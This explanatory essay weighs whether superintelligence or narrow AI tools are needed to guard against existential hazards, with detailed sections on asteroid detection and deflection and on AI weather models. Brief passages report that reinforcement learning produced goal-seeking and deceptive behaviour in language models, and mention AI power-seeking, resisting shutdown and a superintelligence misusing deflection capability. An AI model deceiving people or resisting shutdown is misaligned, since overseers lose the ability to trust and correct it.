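# Does protection from existential hazards require superintelligence, or is narrow defensive AI enough?

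## What is in dispute

An existential hazard is a danger that could cause human extinction or permanently destroy humanity's prospects. Examples include large asteroids, supervolcanoes, nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and the term also covers any danger of the same size that nobody has yet thought of. Many researchers count advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as another existential hazard. AI could also help protect against the others, and people who defend its development often do so for that reason.

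The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that sufficiently advanced AI could remove or reduce many of the other risks to human survival. He means superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work, and his claim applies only if it is aligned, which roughly means that it reliably does what people want. Such a system could advise on the likely consequences of world-scale decisions, help coordinate efforts to avoid war, and counter new bioweapons. He does not consider forgoing superintelligence a safe default, because the risk from other powerful technologies seems likely to grow in the meantime.

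Others claim that specialised tools can give the same protection without the danger. In *Keep the Future Human*, an essay urging governments to stop short of superintelligence, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues that people can create the beneficial technologies with AI tools alone. One argument for this view is that most technical advances have served fairly narrow purposes, and nobody has found the limit of what specialised technology can do. A system that predicts the shapes of proteins, for example, can speed up medicine without any model of the world that includes itself, so it has no basis for seeking power or resisting shutdown. Many such systems, working with one another and with people, might deliver most of what anyone hopes to get from superintelligence. Proponents can accept that a single aligned superintelligence would outperform the whole collection and still hold that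 the difference is not worth the risk.

### Kinds of AI system

Bostrom declines to define his terms precisely because, he says, his argument does not depend on exact definitions. However, whether narrow systems are enough depends on how those terms are defined.

*Narrow AI* is a system built for one domain or task, such as finding asteroids in images, however well it performs there. Chess programs are narrow, and so is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. To make a narrow system, developers choose a numerical score for the task and adjust a neural network until the score improves. Aguirre thinks this method would probably produce better-than-human performance on nearly any discrete, well-defined task that a person can do. He also points out that a narrow system may surprise its makers with its results but not with its scope, and much of the safety case for narrow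 AI rests on this. For example, a chess program may find a move that no grandmaster would, but it will not start doing something other than chess.

*General-purpose AI* performs many different kinds of task, including some that its developers never trained it for. The standard example is today's large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some people call these models narrow because their basic training is to predict words, but Aguirre considers this misleading because predicting text well takes many different abilities.

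*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is a system about as capable as people at nearly all intellectual work. Definitions differ widely. Aguirre reserves "full" AGI for a system that matches or beats top experts at essentially every cognitive task, a standard that no individual human meets. He suggests imagining superintelligence as, at a bare minimum, many such AGIs that each run at a hundred times human speed and coordinate closely.

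An *agent* is a system that pursues goals over many steps and takes actions without a person directing each one. A passive system supplies information and leaves any action to its user. Most products fall somewhere between the two.

### Capability, generality and autonomy

These definitions mix three properties that can vary separately. Capability is how well a system performs, generality is how many kinds of task it can take on, and autonomy is how far it acts on its own. Aguirre names the same three properties but calls capability "intelligence", which is a more loaded word.

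AlphaFold is highly capable but has little generality or autonomy. *The Precipice Revisited*, a 2024 talk by the philosopher Toby Ord on how the risks had changed since his 2020 book *The Precipice*, recalls that biologists had worked out the structures of about 50,000 proteins when he was writing the book. DeepMind has since used AlphaFold to publish 200 million, but the system does nothing with those structures. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, is both capable and autonomous, but only at Go, where it picks every move itself in pursuit of a win. A chatbot that only answers questions can discuss many subjects but depends on a person to act. When developers give the same kind of model tools and let it run, it becomes a general agent. Aguirre's example is Deep Research, an OpenAI assistant from early 2025 that carries out multi-step research on the internet.

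Aguirre thinks the danger, along with much of the economic value, lies where all three properties are high at once. Writing in March 2025, he considered that combination unique to humans. His preferred alternative, "Tool AI", is therefore broader than narrow AI. It may include general-purpose systems at roughly human level, provided that people keep guaranteed control over them. So the position that superintelligence is unnecessary has a strict form, in which narrow systems suffice, and a looser one that allows general systems but withholds either autonomy or superhuman capability.

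It is uncertain whether general AI systems will also be autonomous. In his 2024 talk, Ord observed that language models, unlike the game-playing systems before them, are not inherently agents. He thought this might let laboratories build an aligned AGI that was not an agent, or let governments outlaw advanced agents and keep the benefits of other AI. By late 2025, however, further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outcomes, had produced goal-seeking and even deceptive behaviour in language models, according to the summary of Ord's account in Metacast's *#131 Toby Ord* (2025), the page for a podcast interview. General AI without autonomy still appears possible, but developers have to keep choosing to build it.

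Separating these properties matters because an argument for one can be mistaken for an argument for all of them. For example, if designing a certain drug takes more skill than any chemist has, that is a reason to want a system that is very good at chemistry, but not to want one that is also skilled in diplomacy or one that orders the ingredients by itself.

### The defence chain

To protect against a hazard, someone must detect it, devise a response, decide to use that response, and carry it out. These four steps form a *defence chain*, and a failure at any step can undo good work at the others.

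Covid-19 was not an existential risk, but Ord's account of it covers every link. On detection, he thinks that metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample and compares it with known organisms, would have revealed in 2019 that China faced a new pathogen resembling SARS. This is conjecture, though a reasonable one. Vaccine development, the second link, went far better than expected. Experts had predicted that a vaccine would take at least a couple of years, but several were ready within one. Decision-making went worse. The early unity lasted a few months before opinion polarised along national and political lines, and in Ord's judgement the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention did not live up to their reputations. On carrying out decisions, he credits filtered air with much of the surprisingly low transmission on modern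 aircraft. Extending similar protection to offices and schools would mean upgrading the buildings, which requires money and labour more than invention.

AI tools contribute most obviously to detecting and devising, which largely involve finding patterns and searching through possible designs. Bostrom's claim also covers advice on world-scale decisions and help in avoiding war. These belong to the third link, deciding, where a specialised tool seems to have less to offer. A highly autonomous system might also take over the fourth link. But the more it acts without waiting for approval, the more it also takes over deciding, and protection then depends on whether the system is aligned.

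### How large the hazards are

In *The Precipice*, Ord estimated the chance that each of several hazards would cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. Michael Aird (2020) copied the figures into a public database of such estimates.

| Group | Hazard | Ord's estimate, next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| Natural | Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
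| Natural | Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| | *All natural risks* | *1 in 10,000* |
| Human-made or human-influenced | "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Human-made or human-influenced | Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Human-made or human-influenced | Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Human-made or human-influenced | Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Human-made or human-influenced | Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
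| Human-made or human-influenced | Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Human-made or human-influenced | Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Human-made or human-influenced | Other human-made risks, including nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
| | *All human-made risks* | *1 in 6* |
| | *Total* | *1 in 6* |

These estimates are Ord's own judgements. He asks readers not to treat them as objective or precise, and offers them as a guide to the right order of magnitude. Some are better supported than others. For natural hazards, Aird lists a 2019 calculation by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall based on how long humans have already survived. Using the record of the whole genus *Homo*, they put the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes at probably less than one in a million, or about 1 in 10,000 per century. That record is much weaker evidence about whether a modern civilisation would recover from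 a supervolcano. The nuclear figure is the product of two guesses, a 5% chance of full-scale war this century and a 2% chance that such a war would end humanity's potential. The AI figure is also the product of two guesses, even odds that something more intelligent than humanity would appear this century and a 20% chance that people would then lose control of their future.

Other people's estimates give some idea of how uncertain these guesses are. For asteroids, Pamlin and Armstrong estimated 0.00013% in 2015, close to Ord's 0.0001%. For engineered pandemics, James Fodor, a critic of Ord's book, put the risk of extinction at 0.0002%, while Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe at about 3%, a difference of four orders of magnitude. For AI, estimates in Aird's database range from Fodor's 0.05%, which covers a single pathway, to 50% from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. Aird warns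 that the people making these estimates were often measuring slightly different things and had probably seen one another's answers. Fodor also cautions against taking his own figures very seriously.

Ord returned to four of the estimates in his 2024 talk and said that none had changed much. He thought climate risk had fallen, because emissions were no longer following the worst projected path and scientists had narrowed their estimates of how much warming a given amount of carbon would cause. He thought nuclear risk had risen because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine and because the last major US–Russian arms treaty was due to lapse in 2026. He saw many changes in the risks from pandemics and AI, but no clear overall direction.

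For the dispute over superintelligence, the distribution of risk among hazards matters more than the total. The hazards other than AI itself add up to roughly 9%, and more than nine-tenths of that comes from engineered pandemics, unforeseen human-made risks and the mixed group that includes nanotechnology. Asteroids seem close to ideal for narrow AI because they follow known physics and do not react to the defence, but they contribute almost nothing to the total. An engineered pandemic may have a designer who studies the defences and works around them. Unforeseen hazards are harder still for narrow AI, since nobody can define a score for a task that has not been described. The hazards that narrow AI handles most easily may therefore be the smallest, so it could succeed against many of them and still leave most of the risk in place.

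There are two reasons for caution about this inference. First, some protections do not require anyone to identify the threat in advance. Ord notes that cleaner indoor air works against a wide range of pathogens, including new ones. Second, the ranking depends on the least certain numbers in the table. If Fodor's figure replaces Ord's, engineered pandemics become barely more dangerous than asteroids. The contrast between easy small hazards and hard large ones would remain, but it would depend almost entirely on the unforeseen and "other" human-made risks, which total about 5% and are the hardest entries to check against evidence.

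### Sufficient, helpful or necessary

"We need superintelligence to protect us" can mean at least three things. One is that superintelligence would be *sufficient*, so that if we built and aligned it, the other hazards would fall to a low level. A weaker claim is that it would be *helpful*, lowering the risks further or faster than people could without it. A third is that it is *necessary*, meaning that no combination of narrower systems, institutions and ordinary technology could protect us.

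Different evidence would count against each claim. Necessity fails for a given hazard if one workable defence, complete at all four links, does not need superintelligence. Sufficiency fails if some link stays broken even with superintelligence, for example because governments ignore its advice. Helpfulness is much harder to refute but settles much less, because the drawbacks of something helpful can outweigh its benefits. Bostrom's wording, that advanced AI "could remove or reduce" other risks, commits him only to helpfulness on a large scale. His case for building superintelligence depends on comparing risks, so proof that it was unnecessary would weaken his case but not refute it.

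The opposing slogan, "narrow AI is enough", is just as vague. It could mean that narrow AI is enough by itself, which hardly anyone who has thought about the third and fourth links would defend, or that it is enough in the hands of competent institutions. It also doesn't specify what the protection has to achieve. Ord uses the term *existential security* for a state in which existential risk is low and stays low, which requires much more than stopping one outbreak or deflecting one asteroid.

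The question is also ambiguous about timing, since superintelligence may be necessary eventually without being necessary soon. Aguirre accepts that humanity might one day choose to build more powerful and independent systems, once it has the science and governance to do so safely, but he opposes building them now, in a race between companies and nations.

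## Asteroids and comets

Asteroids are the most favourable case for narrow AI, though they are also one of the smallest risks. Ord estimates the risk at one in a million per century. Astronomers have catalogued more than a million asteroids, so software has plenty of examples to learn from.

Astronomers search mainly for *near-Earth objects*, the asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them within 1.3 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. Those at least 140 metres across can get through the atmosphere and cause continent-scale damage, according to *Expected Impact of Rubin Observatory LSST on NEO Follow-up* (Wagg, Juric and colleagues, 2024). An object would probably have to be at least several kilometres across to threaten humanity as a whole. Astronomers have already found the great majority of near-Earth asteroids over one kilometre, so most of the current search protects cities and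 countries rather than the species.

### From images to an orbit

Machine learning mainly helps to spot objects in images and to reject false detections. Most of the other steps rely on ordinary algorithms.

| Step | What happens | Usual method |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated images | A telescope photographs the same patch of sky two or more times | Scheduling software |
| Subtraction | Software subtracts an older image, so that the fixed stars cancel out | Ordinary image processing |
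| Candidate detections | Software marks the spots and streaks that remain | Brightness thresholds, sometimes neural networks |
| Rejecting artefacts | A classifier discards satellites, cosmic rays and camera faults | Mostly machine learning |
| Linking | Software joins detections that a single orbit could explain | Search algorithms and orbital mechanics |
| Confirmation | Other telescopes observe the candidate again | Statistical scoring to choose targets |
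| Impact probability | Software projects the possible orbits forward | Orbital mechanics |

*Trajectory-Agnostic Asteroid Detection in TESS with Deep Learning* (Powell, Martinez-Palomera et al., 2026) mentions a typical classifier from the ATLAS asteroid survey, a neural network used to check whether four consecutive images contain an asteroid's track. Simple rules can also remove many detections that aren't asteroids. An asteroid moves between images, so a source that keeps reappearing in one place is probably a variable star. In *A Bayesian Approach to Prioritizing the Follow-Up of Near-Earth Objects*, Singh, Jurić and Ivezić (2026) discarded every unidentified source with more than two detections in the same spot. About 25% of the unidentified detections failed this test, but only four of the 6,793 that lay close to a catalogued asteroid did.

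Linking is harder because two or more detections of one moving object on the same night, called a *tracklet*, give its position and motion but not its distance. The software at the Vera C. Rubin Observatory, a large new survey telescope in Chile, needs three tracklets within 15 nights and checks whether one orbit fits them all. Juric, who presented the method at a European Space Agency (ESA) meeting, put the chance of a false link at about 1 in 100,000 once an orbit fits. In full-sky tests the software linked 97% of the objects it should have, although work on near-Earth objects was still under way. Wagg and colleagues note that the third tracklet arrives between two nights and nearly two weeks after the first, which may be too late for an object already close to Earth.

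To calculate the chance of an impact, astronomers generate many slightly different orbits that all fit the observations, project each one forward under gravity, and count how many hit Earth. The estimate changes as more observations narrow the range of orbits, even though the asteroid's path stays the same. In early 2025, the estimated chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth in 2032 rose to about 3%, and then further observations brought it close to zero.

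### What machine learning has added

Astronomers judge a detector by its *recall* and *purity*. Recall, which they often call completeness, is the share of real objects it finds. Purity, or precision, is the share of its detections that are real.

Irureta-Goyena and colleagues (2025) measured the recall and purity of a neural network that searches images from OmegaCAM, a camera on a survey telescope in Chile, without being given locations to check. *Machine Learning Assisted NEO Discovery and Polarimetric Characterisation with Astronomical Surveys* (Verdoes Kleijn, Grobler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the network found 65% of 276 confirmed appearances of near-Earth objects (its recall) and that an estimated 44% of its detections were real (its purity). At those rates, if a batch of images contained 100 such appearances, the network would make about 148 detections, of which 65 would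 be real and 83 false. A stricter threshold would remove many of the false ones but would also lose some faint asteroids. The false detections matter little if a later step can dismiss them automatically, but they could make the search impractical if each one needs an hour on a large telescope.

Conventional software had recovered 40% of the objects on the impact-risk list that should have been visible in OmegaCAM images. The network's rate was 65%, but Verdoes Kleijn and colleagues warn that the two datasets differ too much for a fair comparison.

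Pöntinen and colleagues (2023) trained a convolutional network, a type of neural network suited to images, to find asteroids in simulated images from ESA's Euclid space telescope. It picked up fainter and slower asteroids than a conventional program run on the same kind of images, and detected about 50% more in total. This large gain came from software alone, but real images contain faults that simulations leave out.

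Powell and colleagues used real images from TESS, a NASA satellite built to find planets around other stars. The usual way to find very faint asteroids is to guess a speed and direction, shift successive images to match, and add them together. This brightens an object on the guessed path and blurs the stars, but it misses objects on unexpected paths. The new detector needs no such guess. It takes 64 consecutive frames, covering 32 hours, and estimates the probability that an asteroid is present at each pixel in each frame. The researchers flipped and rotated the training images so that the network would not favour any direction. They also trained one version on the southern sky and tested it on the northern, and did the reverse with another, so that neither was tested on its own training data.

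The results are promising but hard to score. At a threshold where 10% of the flagged pixels were correct, the network detected half of the asteroids at magnitude 21.1. At a threshold where 50% were correct, that limit was magnitude 19.6, so an asteroid had to be about four times brighter. However, the catalogue that supplied the right answers is incomplete, and some pixels counted as false may belong to undiscovered asteroids. Powell and colleagues therefore left out the pixels on which the network was most certain, assuming that the catalogue was often wrong there. They concede that the network performs extremely poorly if the catalogue is taken at face value. The network also tends to give low scores to very fast objects, which is unfortunate because fast motion across the sky often means that an object is close.

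### The search in late 2026

NASA has estimated that about 25,000 near-Earth objects are larger than 140 metres, and surveys have found roughly 45% of them. In 2005 the US Congress told NASA to find 90% by 2020. NASA still had not met that target in 2025, when *The Roman Space Telescope as a Planetary Defense Asset* described the next generation of telescopes.

Rubin should speed up the search considerably. Its first public images revealed more than 2,100 new small bodies, including seven near-Earth objects, and it is forecast to find about 127,000 new near-Earth objects over its ten-year survey. *Assessing the Vera Rubin Observatory's Ability to Discover Asteroid Impactors* (2026) cites simulations predicting that Rubin will discover roughly 53% of near-Earth objects over 140 metres. In 2027, NASA plans to launch NEO Surveyor, a space telescope designed to find at least two-thirds of the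 objects over 140 metres by detecting their heat rather than reflected sunlight. Software makes both projects more productive, but most of the improvement comes from bigger mirrors, better detectors and observing from space.

Rubin will also create more follow-up work for other observatories. Astronomers post likely near-Earth objects on a public confirmation page so that other telescopes can observe them again, and they currently add 5 to 27 a night. Wagg and colleagues simulated Rubin's first year and found that the observatory would add about 129 a night under the existing rules, roughly eight times the present load. Only about 11 of these (8.3%) would be near-Earth objects. Most of the rest would be faint asteroids from the main belt between Mars and Jupiter.

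The group then tried to predict which candidates Rubin would see again on its own, so that other telescopes could ignore them. Their algorithm was right 68% of the time and cut the list to 64 candidates a night, but the share of near-Earth objects on it barely changed. Even perfect prediction would have left 55 a night. Few other telescopes can help, because many of Rubin's discoveries are too faint for them.

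Singh and colleagues looked instead at digest2, the program that selects candidates for the page. A slow, faint speck may be a small asteroid nearby or a large one far away. Their replacement, pneo, covers every distance that fits the tracklet and weights each by the number of objects of that kind in a model of the Solar System. It also makes an important correction for distance. The number of possible positions and velocities within a given patch of sky and range of apparent motion grows with the fourth power of distance, so doubling the distance gives 16 times as many. Digest2 omits this factor and so misclassifies many distant objects as near ones.

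On simulated tracklets, 96% of pneo's selections were near-Earth objects, against 48% for digest2 at the same recall. Wagg and colleagues used different samples, so the 48% does not conflict with their 8.3%. On real Rubin data the advantage was smaller, with pneo's share 1.4 to 1.7 times digest2's. The test also found seven known near-Earth objects in Rubin's images that nobody had reported from those images. Other observers first reported four of them 11 to 16 days after Rubin imaged them. This may be the most useful software gain in the pipeline, and it came from probability theory and orbital mechanics, without a neural network.

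### Deflection

If astronomers find a threatening asteroid early enough, a small push can prevent an impact. A push along the direction of travel changes the time the asteroid takes to orbit the Sun, so the shift in its position grows with every orbit. As a rule of thumb, moving an asteroid by one Earth radius takes a change in speed of about 7 centimetres per second divided by the number of years available. With ten years of warning, the required change is about 7 millimetres per second.

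NASA tested this method on 26 September 2022, when its 500-kilogram DART spacecraft hit Dimorphos, a harmless asteroid about 151 metres wide that circles a larger one called Didymos. Dimorphos had taken 11 hours and 55 minutes to complete an orbit. The impact shortened that by 33 minutes, much more than scientists had predicted, and changed the asteroid's speed by a little under 3 millimetres per second. The same push would take roughly 25 years to move a lone asteroid of that size by one Earth radius, so a real defence would probably need a heavier spacecraft or more than one.

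The change in speed follows from momentum: Δv = βmu/M, where m and u are the spacecraft's mass and speed, M is the asteroid's mass, and β accounts for the extra push from debris flying backwards. If no debris escaped, β would be 1. Estimates after the impact were well above 2, so the debris contributed more momentum than the spacecraft did. But these estimates assume a mass for Dimorphos, which nobody had measured.

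ESA sent its Hera spacecraft to do so, and released the first close-up images on 25 November 2026. IT-Online's *Hera reveals stadium-sized crater from controlled asteroid impact* (2026) describes a crater that spans the width of Dimorphos and has flattened the face that DART struck. The rest of the asteroid's surface looks much as it did in 2022, but Dimorphos is now tumbling chaotically, and hundreds of boulders a few metres across surround the pair. The images suggest that deflection is powerful but less predictable than a collision between solid balls. A much harder blow might break up an asteroid like this instead of moving it in one piece. Hera is due to release two small satellites in January 2027, one of which will use radar to look inside Dimorphos.

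### What remains hard

Large bodies are hard to deflect because they are heavy. A one-kilometre asteroid as dense as Dimorphos has about 290 times its mass, and a ten-kilometre one about 290,000 times. The US National Research Council concluded in *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) that nuclear explosions were the only practical option then available against objects larger than about a kilometre. No one has tested a nuclear explosion on an asteroid.

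Long-period comets are large and arrive with little warning. They spend most of their orbits far beyond the planets, where they are too faint to see, and may visit the inner Solar System only once in recorded history. Astronomers discovered Comet Siding Spring in January 2013, and it passed about 140,000 kilometres from Mars in October 2014. If a comet were heading for Earth, 21 months would leave hardly any time to design, build and launch a mission to stop it, let alone for a small push to move it off course. Surveys that detect fainter objects and spacecraft kept ready for launch would help.

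Some objects approach from the direction of the Sun, where ground-based telescopes can search only around twilight. The asteroid that exploded over Chelyabinsk in 2013 came from that direction, and nobody saw it beforehand. Rubin plans a twilight survey, but *On the Need for a Near-Earth Object Characterization Constellation in Low-Earth Orbit* (2023) points out that the bright, changing sky will limit it. NEO Surveyor can look closer to the Sun, but ground-based telescopes won't be able to refine the orbits of the objects it discovers there until those objects move into a darker part of the sky.

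Money is another constraint. DART cost $330 million and Hera €360 million, as Physics World's *European Space Agency launches Hera mission to investigate asteroid ‘crash-scene’* reports, and together they have tested one method on one small asteroid. Funding also has to arrive in time. The asteroid Apophis will pass about 32,000 kilometres above Earth on 13 April 2029, and ESA plans to study it with a mission called Ramses, according to ETV Bharat's *Hera Probe Reveals Stadium-Sized Crater On Asteroid Hit By NASA Spacecraft* (2026). The flyby is safe and offers a rare chance to watch Earth's gravity act on an asteroid at close range. If a spacecraft missed its launch for lack of funds, better software could not recover that chance.

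### Sagan's objection

The astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in *Dangers of Asteroid Deflection* (1994) that anyone able to push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it. Harmless asteroids that pass fairly close greatly outnumber those on a collision course, so there would be many that a reckless government could redirect. Catastrophic natural impacts are so rare that even a small chance of misuse could outweigh the protection. Sagan favoured searching for asteroids but wanted to delay building the means to deflect them.

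The main reply is that deflecting an asteroid away from Earth is much easier than steering one into it. A defender only has to make the asteroid miss, and can push harder than necessary. An attacker needs a suitable asteroid, a push of almost exactly the right size, and probably several corrections over many years, all in view of other countries' telescopes. An unexpectedly large effect like DART's would help a defender but spoil an attack. A government with such abilities would also probably already have nuclear missiles, which arrive within an hour.

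These replies seem convincing for spacecraft like DART, but they are weaker for future systems that could steer large asteroids continuously. Sagan's preference for waiting also carries a risk, because if a comet were discovered 21 months before impact, there would be no time to develop a defense from scratch.

### What a superintelligence would add

Superintelligence would probably add little to detection beyond better use of the same data, because no amount of intelligence can recover light that a telescope never collected. Singh and colleagues note that if their method's model of the asteroid population is correct, no other method can miss fewer near-Earth objects for the same telescope time spent on false candidates. A superintelligence could improve the model, search old images more thoroughly and design better telescopes, but astronomers and narrow software are already doing all three.

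A superintelligence could contribute more to devising a response. Present methods may be adequate for a 150-metre asteroid with decades of warning, but they offer little against a ten-kilometre comet with less than two years. Faster propulsion or a better way to use nuclear explosives might make a defence against such a comet possible, and a superintelligence might invent them sooner than people would. It would still need to know what the target is made of, which takes a visit or at least close observation.

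Calculation alone cannot settle whether to attempt a deflection. For example, an attempt that falls short could move the impact point from one country to another. A superintelligence could estimate the odds for each country, as existing orbital software can, but governments would still have to agree on who should bear the risk.

Deflecting an asteroid requires some autonomy but very little general intelligence. The DART spacecraft steered itself for its last four hours using software built only for that task. The larger obstacle is the lack of ready rockets and spacecraft, which a superintelligence in charge of factories and launch sites might produce much faster. But Sagan warned that deflection technology could also be used to direct asteroids at Earth. The best reply is that no present government can aim them precisely enough, and that reply would no longer hold because such a system could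 aim them far more precisely.

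## Extreme weather and climate change

Weather forecasting is probably narrow AI's clearest success against a natural hazard so far, but much of that success has little to do with existential risk, because no single storm or heatwave threatens humanity. Ord put the existential risk from climate change at 1 in 1,000 over the next century. That risk comes from long-term warming, and better forecasts do not reduce the greenhouse gases that cause it.

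### How a learned weather model works

A conventional weather model divides the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid and uses the laws of physics to calculate how each cell changes over the next few minutes. A supercomputer repeats the calculation until it reaches the day being forecast. The best-known such model is the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

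A learned model replaces those equations with a neural network. Developers train it on a *reanalysis*, a reconstruction of past weather that combines old observations with a physics-based model. Most use ECMWF's ERA5, usually from 1979 onwards, on a grid of about a million points. They give the network the state of the atmosphere at one moment, have it predict the state six hours later, and adjust the network to reduce the error. To forecast further ahead, the software uses each prediction as the next starting point, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps.

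AI weather models forecast in steps, and errors build up from one step to the next. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) describes two remedies. Pangu-Weather combines separate networks for steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours, and FuXi switches to a different network every five days.

Forecasters also need to know how likely each outcome is, so they run an *ensemble* of dozens of forecasts with small variations. If 15 of 50 forecasts put a city above 40°C, the estimated probability is 30%. Learned models can produce large ensembles with little computing power because each forecast takes minutes on a single graphics chip. However, most of them still take their starting conditions from a physics-based system. ECMWF is trying to remove that dependence. Its *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a system that forecasts directly from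 observations in real time.

### Skill and operational use

ECMWF put its own learned model, AIFS, into operation on 25 February 2025, according to ECMWF's *Newsletter #187*. A version that runs 51 forecasts at a time followed on 1 July, and ECMWF upgraded both in May 2026. Both versions run alongside the IFS.

*An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that AIFS leads the IFS by 12 to 24 hours in the medium range, so a five-day AIFS forecast is about as good as a four- to four-and-a-half-day IFS forecast. The ensemble version improves on its physics-based counterpart by up to 25%, although ECMWF found that it did worse high in the atmosphere.

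Google released WeatherNext 3 in September 2026. It produces hourly forecasts at a resolution of up to 5 kilometres, and Google says the model's rainfall forecasts are 60% better than its predecessor's (RTTNews, *Google Unveils WeatherNext 3 AI Model For More Accurate Weather Forecasts*, 2026). Google also claims that the model's cyclone forecasts can give an extra day of warning.

Independent tests support part of that claim. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard et al., 2026) compared FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, with the IFS ensemble on 41 tropical cyclones from 2025. FGN forecast the storm's position better for about 90% of them, but it tended to underestimate the strongest winds, while the IFS stayed within 10% on average. Evacuation planners need to know both where a storm will go and how strong it will be.

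Weather services have been cautious for this reason. The UK's Met Office is testing WeatherNext 3, but its severe weather warnings still rely on physics-based models, and its *Exploring future forecasting* describes AI as a complement to those models.

### Storms missing from the training data

The most damaging events are rare, so a learned model has few examples of them and sometimes none. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested what happens when it has none. They trained 25 versions of the learned model FourCastNet, five on each of five datasets, and used them to forecast 20 storms of Category 5, the highest on the usual scale. Lower air pressure at the centre means a stronger storm, and in the ERA5 weather dataset, roughly 988 hectopascals (hPa) marks Category 3 and 970 hPa marks Category 5.

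| Training data | What the researchers removed | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing | Fairly good, slightly too weak |
| Random cut | A random quarter of the data, but no strong cyclones | About the same as the full set |
| No strong cyclones | All samples with tropical pressure below 988 hPa | Far too weak, barely below 980 hPa |
| None in the Western Pacific | The same, in that ocean only | Below 970 hPa for many storms there, though worse than the full set |
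| None in the North Atlantic | The same, in that ocean only | Also much better than with no strong cyclones at all |

The random cut rules out the quantity of data as the cause. In 2023, Hurricane Lee strengthened by 140 kilometres per hour within a day, but the versions trained without strong cyclones predicted that it would weaken at first and then reach about Category 3. Their output gave no sign of the error. They also matched the other versions on ordinary weather, weaker storms and storm tracks, so average scores would not have revealed the fault.

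Strong tropical cyclones from another ocean helped the model, but the many winter storms with equally low pressure still in the training data did not, because they form by a different mechanism. The model could apply what it had learned to a new place when the physics was similar, but it could not extrapolate from weak cyclones to strong ones. Sun and colleagues expect other learned models to have the same limitation, although they tested only one model and one kind of hazard.

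### Record-breaking weather

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, studied actual record-breaking weather instead of removing data. They found the highest and lowest values between 1979 and 2017 for each calendar month at every point on land outside Antarctica. They then collected the 2020 values that fell outside this range, including 162,751 heat records. A single heatwave can account for many of these records because it covers many points.

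Most of the AI models beat HRES, the high-resolution version of the IFS, when scored across all weather, but HRES predicted record-breaking weather better at almost every forecast range. The AI models underestimated record heat, and their errors grew almost in proportion to how far the temperature exceeded the old record, as if their forecasts had a soft ceiling near that record.

Later work has weakened this conclusion. The AI models in the study each gave a single forecast, and developers had typically trained them to minimise squared error, which rewards predicting the average of the possible outcomes. If tomorrow has an equal chance of reaching 36°C or 42°C, the best forecast by that measure is 39°C, even if 39°C is very unlikely. HRES instead simulates one possible future, which may include the extreme.

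Scoring only the days when a record occurred also favours models that predict records too often, because it ignores false alarms. Zhang and colleagues knew this and ran other checks, in which HRES also did best. But *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several scoring methods on the same data and found that the best model depended on the method. HRES tended to do better when only observed records were scored, and AI models generally did better when false alarms also counted. The AI models typically erred by missing records, and HRES by predicting records that did not happen.

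Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, compared AI ensembles with numerical ones, which is fairer. They scored the probability each system gave to record heat in its forecasts for 2022. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 scored 24% better than the IFS. Between 39% and 45% of records were hotter than every forecast in the IFS ensemble, against 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. A standard statistical correction reduced the IFS figure to between 9% and 16%, but the AI models still had better overall scores.

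What counts as a record depends on the dataset. ERA5 contained 622,799 heat records for 2022 and ECMWF's operational data contained 795,818, but only 317,268 appeared in both. The AI models' lead largely disappeared when Wessel and colleagues checked the forecasts against ERA5, but it returned when they used weather station data, with WeatherNext 2 leading by 10% three days ahead. About half of the station records were still hotter than every forecast in the AI ensembles.

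The best learned models now seem at least as good as physics-based ones at forecasting record heat like that of 2022. But Wessel and colleagues say their results do not rule out that these models would do poorly on an event far outside their training data, and the researchers did not repeat the experiment of removing the strongest events from that data.

Developers could also add simulated examples of missing events to the training data. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) made small changes to the starting conditions of a simulation of Hurricane Fiona, which had moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. The simulated storm turned west towards the United States, as Hurricane Sandy had in 2012, with a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. This approach only covers dangers that someone has thought to simulate.

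### Climate emulators

A *climate emulator* uses similar methods to estimate the statistics of weather over years or decades, such as how often a region will have severe heatwaves. Its main advantage is speed. Sun and colleagues note that learned models run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than physics-based ones, so researchers can simulate enough years to count very rare events.

ACE2, from the Allen Institute for AI, simulates the atmosphere in six-hour steps, using prescribed sea-surface temperatures and carbon dioxide levels. It simulates about 1,500 years per day of computing. Google's NeuralGCM calculates large-scale air movements from physics and uses machine learning for smaller-scale processes such as cloud formation. SamudrACE, a 2025 successor to ACE2, adds a learned model of the ocean.

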